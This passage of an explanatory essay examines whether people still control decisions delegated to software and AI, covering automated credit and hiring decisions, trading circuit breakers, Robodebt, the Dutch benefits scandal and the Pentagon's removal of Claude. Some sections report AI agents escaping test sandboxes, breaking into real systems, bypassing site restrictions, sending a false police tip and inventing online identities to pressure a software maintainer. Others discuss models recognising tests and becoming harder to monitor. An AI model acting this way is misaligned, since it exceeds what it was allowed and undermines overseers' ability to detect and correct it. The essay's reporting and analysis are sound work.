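The same reasoning applies to a recruiter who approves the top ten of 400 ranked applications. If the ranking almost always determines who is rejected, the software has made those decisions, and the employer can't avoid the law by pointing to the recruiter's approval. It also applies to a bank whose loan officers can override a score but rarely do.

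The court set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, and counting how often decisions match the score would not be enough to show strong reliance. Loan officers might reject 95 percent of low-scoring applicants because they follow the score, or because they have read the same unpaid bills and reached the same view. A bank could find out which by giving several officers the same application with different scores and comparing their decisions. If the decisions vary with the score, it strongly influences them.

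We also learn little from the ruling about whether anyone could reverse the decision. The law allows fully automated decisions if a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. So a machine can make a decision in the court's sense while people keep the power to reverse it. The court strengthened that power in February 2025, after a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

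Article 22 of the GDPR remains the EU's basic rule on automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it, but the Parliament and member states must approve any change. The AI Act's requirements for human oversight will also cover recruitment and credit scoring, but not before December 2027. Until then, Europeans denied a job or loan because of an automated score have to rely mainly on older privacy and discrimination laws. Those laws can work, and courts and governments have ended several automated public schemes, but the laws usually help people only after a decision has harmed them.

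### Decisions too fast for people

A loan officer could reread an application, but trading software places orders within thousandths of a second, too fast for anyone to reconsider them. Financial markets are therefore a test of whether people can control decisions they are too slow to make or check themselves.

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 when an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and were tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company had set its computer program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to a joint report by two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

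High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very quickly, bought some of the contracts and passed them on to one another. This increased trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. During one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The volume looked like demand, but there were hardly any real buyers. At its low point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, on the day.

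At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, their price steadied and then rose. Many individual shares kept falling for a few minutes, and some sold for a penny. Most prices had recovered by three o'clock, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. The event became known as the Flash Crash.

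The five-second pause in trading was too short for a person to work out what had gone wrong. It helped because people had already chosen when trading would stop, and the rule took effect automatically. This partly answers Norbert Wiener's worry that machines might act too fast for their operators to intervene.

Regulators then extended such *circuit breakers*, which automatically halt trading after a large price movement. Under rules that began in 2013, a share in a large company generally cannot trade more than 5 percent above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 percent. The 7 percent rule stopped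 the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

These limits can fail or do harm themselves. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading halts made it difficult to price funds that held the halted shares. Limits on price movements protect a market from wild prices, but they don't protect a firm from errors in its own software. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost about $460 million while staff struggled to find the cause. Regulators had already adopted rules requiring firms to check orders before sending them, and Knight later paid a penalty for inadequate controls.

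Trading is also unusually easy to limit. Everyone can see the price, an exchange can stop all its participants at once, and a five-minute delay does most investors little harm. Hiring has no comparable number that jumps when software starts rejecting good applicants. An army can stop its own targeting system but not the enemy's. So the success of circuit breakers is good evidence that people can control some very fast decisions without approving each one, but it may not carry over to slower and less visible decisions.

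### Has anyone let AI choose the goals?

In all of these cases, people chose the system's purpose. No government or large company is publicly known to have given AI the authority to set its own aims, although some announcements have made it sound that way.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would make public contracts free of corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human kept the legal authority. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that a national AI system would join its cabinet as an adviser from January 2026. In 2024 International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave an AI system a place at its board meetings as a non-voting observer.

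These titles are mostly publicity, but an adviser without a vote can still greatly influence the agenda. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to envisage chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. If so, even a leading defender of the early-stage view expects AI to make many of companies' decisions.

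A chief executive who took such advice could still dismiss the adviser. But the SCHUFA test would apply here too, at least by analogy. If directors almost always adopted the strategy an AI proposed, and would have adopted a different one had the AI proposed it, their votes would not show that they had chosen the company's direction. Board minutes could help reveal this, but only if they recorded which proposals came from AI and which the directors rejected.

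## Do people still decide how AI itself is developed?

The people who run an AI company make choices that influence many later decisions elsewhere. They decide how reliable a model must be before its release, what it will refuse to do, and how closely others can watch it work. Anthropic's staff, for example, decided when Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve its actions. If an AI system wrote a supermarket chain's strategy and the directors always adopted it, most of the effects would stop at the chain, but AI systems that took over the choices made at an AI company would shape the systems to which banks, hospitals and armies later hand decisions. A flaw in one model's aims could also pass to its successors.

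### Doing the research and choosing its direction

AI now does most of the programming at the leading laboratories. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026). By May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thinks is also somewhat high.

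People still have to decide what to build, and Claude is much better at reaching a goal than at choosing one. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 the sped-up code ran on average about three times as fast as the original, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. But Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test doesn't measure whether Claude would pick a problem worth solving.

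In April 2026 Anthropic also published the results of a research project, run by Claude agents, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

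To measure judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time, so always following the model's advice would have avoided many mistakes but also discarded many good decisions.

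Anthropic accepts that choosing problems may be the most important part of research, but argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. This argument is about how fast AI will improve. Whether people are still in charge depends on whether they choose the aims and understand the options, and their understanding looks less secure. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they take effect. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

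### Who judges how fast this is going?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

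Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress may require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. AI models improve partly through more training computing power and partly through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by a factor of four to nine. Cotra guesses that the required factor is now about ten, since the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally put it at 12. The calculation depends on a very simple model of research progress, but it suggests that the human share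 of this work is already small.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning level at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. Passing it would not mean that people could no longer regain control. In August, Anthropic's public report said that it had not reached a factor of two. The private version called a factor above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the warning level (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the level for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already had.

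People at Anthropic therefore still decide what to do about the acceleration, but they also decide whether their own rule has come into force. Outsiders can't easily check that second decision, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

### Agents that left their tests

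Anthropic's agents have also done things that nobody at the company chose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left the tests connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records, found three of the cases and disclosed them on 30 July. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August while assembling records for METR. In the roughly seven months between, Anthropic had built several more capable models. One of them, Mythos 5, was involved in the cases disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

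Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per flagged record, a person would have needed more than 75 working years, so staff could choose what to search for but had to rely on an AI to review the records.

In October Anthropic disclosed less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Fortune reported that in July a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and that the police called the two-month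 delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, and the company later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in an incident of its own, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's human maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

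All three organisations kept the power to respond, and at least two used it to halt tests or cut off web access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest security tests, then restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of them around the end of September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has built that blocks an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. These losses of control were recoverable. The seven-month delay is more worrying than any single action, because people can't correct a model they are still building on if they don't know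 it has misbehaved.

### How much does a low risk rating show?

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from it as low. Test results gave some support for this rating. In a deliberately weakened enclosure, the model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of the laboratories, tentatively agrees with the rating. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he disputes Anthropic's decision that the model did not cross the company's warning level for automated research.

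Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the model's awareness of being tested appeared to affect a choice it made in 43 percent of one set of Anthropic's test records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic reports the awareness but says little about whether it makes the model behave better or worse. When AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

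Monitoring a model in use could compensate for unreliable tests, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. The low rating may well be right, and people did decide to release the model, but they relied on evidence that is becoming harder to interpret.

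### Has competition already taken the decision away?

Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can get back out, so taken literally, the phrase means that nobody can now stop the development of much more powerful AI.

The usual argument for this is that each company fears its rivals will overtake it if it slows down. It has little to do with AI systems seizing power. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads but achieve little else. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Two months later, Anthropic released a stronger model. The same pressure could affect safety features. After reports that OpenAI's model Astra was hard to monitor, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he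 wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW (2026). If one company gained an advantage from a model that people could not easily monitor, its rivals would be tempted to follow.

AI companies' spending commitments strengthen the argument. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, Fortune reported in November. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate it would take about 13 years to bring in as much as it has committed to spend. If it paused, it would still owe much of the money and would lose the growth it needs to pay. Anthropic and OpenAI were also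 preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Governments also have reasons to let AI development continue. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI, and a government that halted data centre construction would give up some of that growth.

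These pressures are real, but they do not show that people have stopped deciding. Under majority rule, no member of a committee of five can pass a motion alone, but the committee can still pass one. The AI companies are in a worse position because they have no vote that would bind them all. Whether they could agree to stop depends on what each of them wants.

Suppose there are only two laboratories, and one of them values the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented.

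| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory continues | 3 | 2 |

This laboratory likes a joint pause best but does not want to be the only one to stop. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pausing is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. Inspections that made the laboratory confident that its rival would pause could therefore be enough to lead both to pause.

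Suppose instead that the laboratory would most like to continue while its rival stops, and values that outcome at 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever the rival does, so inspections alone would not change the laboratory's choice. A government could still change it by imposing a penalty worth more than 2 on any laboratory that continued.

Anthropic's stated position matches the table. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it warns that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A pause would require several companies in several countries to take part, under agreed rules for starting it, ending it and settling disputes. An American penalty would not bind a Chinese company. The trust and means of inspection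 needed for earlier arms control agreements took decades to build.

"Nobody can stop alone" therefore describes the companies' position well, but it doesn't show that nobody decides. Executives signed the spending commitments, and investors still seem to think that politics could slow the construction. When technology shares fell sharply in November, Reuters reported that some investors worried the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow it. Competition doesn't settle every release either. OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios, although rivals were close behind. If joint action proved impossible, people would have lost control of the pace of AI development to their own rivalry rather than to AI systems.

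Altman doesn't take his own phrase literally. In the 2025 essay, he urges society to start deciding on broad limits for AI, which would be pointless if nobody could still impose them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is far more alarmed and thinks AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people. He still writes that the laboratories could choose to stop, or that others could stop them.

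### What can outsiders do, and have they done it?

The European Commission has the strongest public powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is small beside its spending commitments, so losing access to European customers would probably worry it more. The Commission is not known to have fined any of the leading laboratories or restricted their sales. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents, perhaps that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, in which case it might not cover tests inside a laboratory.

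In the United States, the main public arrangement is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. According to Reuters, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline has passed, so nobody can yet tell whether the companies will comply or what would happen if they didn't.

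Outside assessors already work within some laboratories. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. The terms of an earlier review of its safety report did allow a veto, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, under which it may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Assessors have already added to what the public knows, since Anthropic found its January incident while preparing records for METR. However, they can't order a company to stop, and they are there because the companies invited them.

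The closest thing to an attempt to stop research involved encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government then asked them to pause that work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with it.

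In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI responded that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but did not consider them an immediate threat. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against people using their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies stopped. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

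The request is disputed and outsiders don't know how fully the companies complied, so this doesn't prove that a government can stop AI research. But the companies did report a dangerous discovery before publishing it, and they limited who could use it, even though they were competing with each other. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in something like "a secret regulatory regime". If so, officials have used their influence over AI development more often than the public record shows. Voters and foreign governments will live with the results, but they can't see how those officials decide.

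## Can decisions be taken back from AI?

Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's reported request stopped any research. But when an institution withdraws an automated system, they can often see who ordered the withdrawal, how long it took and who did the work afterwards. Withdrawals are therefore the most direct test of whether people have crossed a threshold. If a withdrawal succeeds with bearable consequences, people had not crossed one for that decision. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the people who made it may have lacked the power to succeed or may not have tried very hard.

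In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people who had lost control to AI might never regain it. The AI systems might choose not to give it back. People might have lost the skills to do the work themselves. Organisations might have built AI into so many decisions that removing it would be very costly and complex. Boudreaux describes a hypothetical end state, but each reason can apply on a smaller scale today. For example, an institution that benefits from a system may refuse to give it up, even if the software has no aims of its own.

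### Robodebt

In July 2015 the Australian government began testing a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total. The software divided that total by 26 and used the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job. The software would average their earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. If they claimed benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no income, it would treat the A$1,000 as undeclared earnings in each of those 13 fortnights and calculate a debt.

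Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year. After the scheme went national in 2016, the government sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old.

A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. Journalists and a campaign called #NotMyDebt publicised false debts from late 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Individuals could win their cases, but the software kept issuing debts to everyone else.

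Victoria Legal Aid took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019, more than four years after the first trials, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and the court declared the debt of one woman, Deanna Amato, unlawful. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission reported in July 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

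### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. From 2013, a risk-scoring model helped choose which benefit claims its staff examined. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk, and that officials who examined high-scoring claims received no explanation of the scores.

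Some of the false accusations predate the model, so software was only part of the problem. The tax authority and the courts also read the law so strictly that parents who could not document a minor part of their childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, and some owed tens of thousands of euros.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers set the advice aside. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority that year, and from 2018 journalists at RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* and two members of parliament uncovered much more. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years. The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020. A parliamentary inquiry reported that December,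 and the government resigned on 15 January 2021. Officials first estimated that the scandal had harmed about 26,000 parents but have since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for full compensation in 2025.

### Why did it take so long?

Both systems were simple by today's standards, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. Neither had any means of preventing a shutdown. Officials still knew how to ask for payslips and judge a claim, so lost skills and the cost of removing the systems don't explain the delay. Both institutions carried on despite good legal advice that they were in the wrong.

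This resembles Boudreaux's first reason, except that officials, rather than AI systems, held on to the power to decide. The two governments had not lost control, since they could have stopped at any time, but the people they accused had almost no control for years. Refunds came too late for those who had lost homes or relationships, and some families blamed Robodebt for the suicide of a relative.

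People regained control through courts, journalists and public inquiries, none of which depended on the software. The harm was also easy to see, which helped. Everyone accused under Robodebt received a demand for a specific sum, and hundreds of thousands of people could make the same complaint. An applicant whom ranking software puts 300th out of 400 may never learn that software was involved. These cases are therefore good evidence that democracies can take decisions back from machines, but weaker evidence that they can do so when victims don't know they were harmed or can't find one another.

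### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US military faced a harder test in 2026, when it tried to remove Anthropic's Claude, a model it was using in a war. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" (Fortune, 2026). The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

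On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing systems. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced he would label the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from doing any business with it (Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* describes both orders). The bombing of Iran began the next day, and CBS News reported that American forces used Claude in the strikes.

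A memo of 6 March gave military units 180 days to remove Claude. It covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Under the memo, units could apply to keep the model for critical operations if "no viable alternative exists" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations to other models (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

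Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and the first memo's 180 days on 2 September, but a second memo, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September. On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the targeting system Maven had switched "months ago". It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished on time.

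The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic could be punished, but not about the Pentagon's right to stop buying from it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the wider measures against Anthropic but left the military free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label by two votes to one in a separate case (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to rehear that case, Vincent reported.

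### What did the Pentagon take back?

Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The slow parts were getting security approval for the replacement, disconnecting Claude from each system built around it, and retraining staff. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes might keep looking for those while the new model made different ones. So the switch may have temporarily weakened human checks on AI during a war.

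Still, if Michael's figure is right, a large institution that depends heavily on an AI supplier can move most of its work elsewhere in about six and a half months. The cost of removal, Boudreaux's third reason, slowed the withdrawal but did not prevent most of it.

Conditions for the switch were unusually favourable, though. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at a nominal price, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. Rivals were also eager to replace it, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Michael, who had reason to present the move as a success, said that it had "been great" and that some users preferred the new models. He also conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model.

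The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's AI with others. By the end of August it had added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini on its general AI portal (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official with access to the portal told staff to run all their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The military was therefore becoming less dependent on Anthropic and probably more dependent on AI. Nobody ordered analysts to go back to summarising intelligence by hand, so the episode doesn't show whether they could.

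It also matters who regains control, because a government can take a decision back from a supplier and become freer to hand it to a machine. The Pentagon ended a private company's veto over how it uses a model, and the appeals court took seriously the danger that a restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation. But one of the limits the Pentagon escaped would have kept people involved in decisions to kill.

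### Do people keep the skills?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without the AI, and the study compared these, over the first three months after it was introduced, with unaided examinations from the three months before.

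| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could have been small.

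The doctors may have become less attentive because they expected the software to point things out, but the figures also fit other explanations. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 percent more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. They also found adenomas less often with AI than they had earlier without it. If AI helps and the doctors had only become worse at working alone, they should have found adenomas more often with AI than they had earlier without it. Something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and it did not test whether the doctors recovered after a few months of unaided work.

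A later experiment gives stronger evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. Because the assignment was random, the difference is easier to attribute to AI than the one in Poland, but the study was small and the quiz came straight after the tasks.

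Taking decisions back from AI may depend more on whether beginners learn the skill than on whether experts get rusty. An experienced doctor who has become careless could probably improve with practice. But if a generation of doctors never learns to examine a bowel without AI software, a hospital that wants to abandon the software will have to wait for new doctors to train, and someone will have to be able to teach them.

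Aviation suggests that people can deliberately maintain their skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with various kinds of automation turned off. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but they often struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. American regulators urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often. A hospital could similarly reserve some examinations for doctors working without AI, though it would have to accept a few worse results if the AI is better.

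### What happens when AI services fail?

Outages show how people cope when they lose AI unexpectedly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimates that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The programmers may have quickly returned to working without AI, but Italians also made more use of tools for getting around the block, so some may have regained access to ChatGPT. AI also did far less of programmers' work in 2023 than it does now.

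Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors waited instead of doing the analysis themselves. A delay that does little harm to an investor could seriously harm a hospital patient.

Most AI outages affect a single company, and users can switch to a competitor, as the Pentagon did. They could not do so if every service failed at once. The closest example so far comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta had pilots and aircraft, but its crew-tracking software could not keep up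 with the changes, and staff could not match crews to flights quickly enough without it.

The hospitals and Delta recovered mainly by getting their software back, and some of the Italian programmers may have done the same. Outages therefore show that people can manage without a system for hours or days, often badly, but not that they could manage without it permanently. A hospital may cope for an afternoon by postponing everything difficult until the next day.

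### When could AI manage without people?

AI still depends on people, even where they have lost the skills to replace it. Workers mine the raw materials for its chips, run the chip factories and repair the power stations. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes watching for the day when AI no longer needs this labour. A self-sufficient AI population would control enough mines, factories and robots to maintain itself and keep growing without any human labour, physical or mental, even if a plague killed everyone.

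In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about robots.

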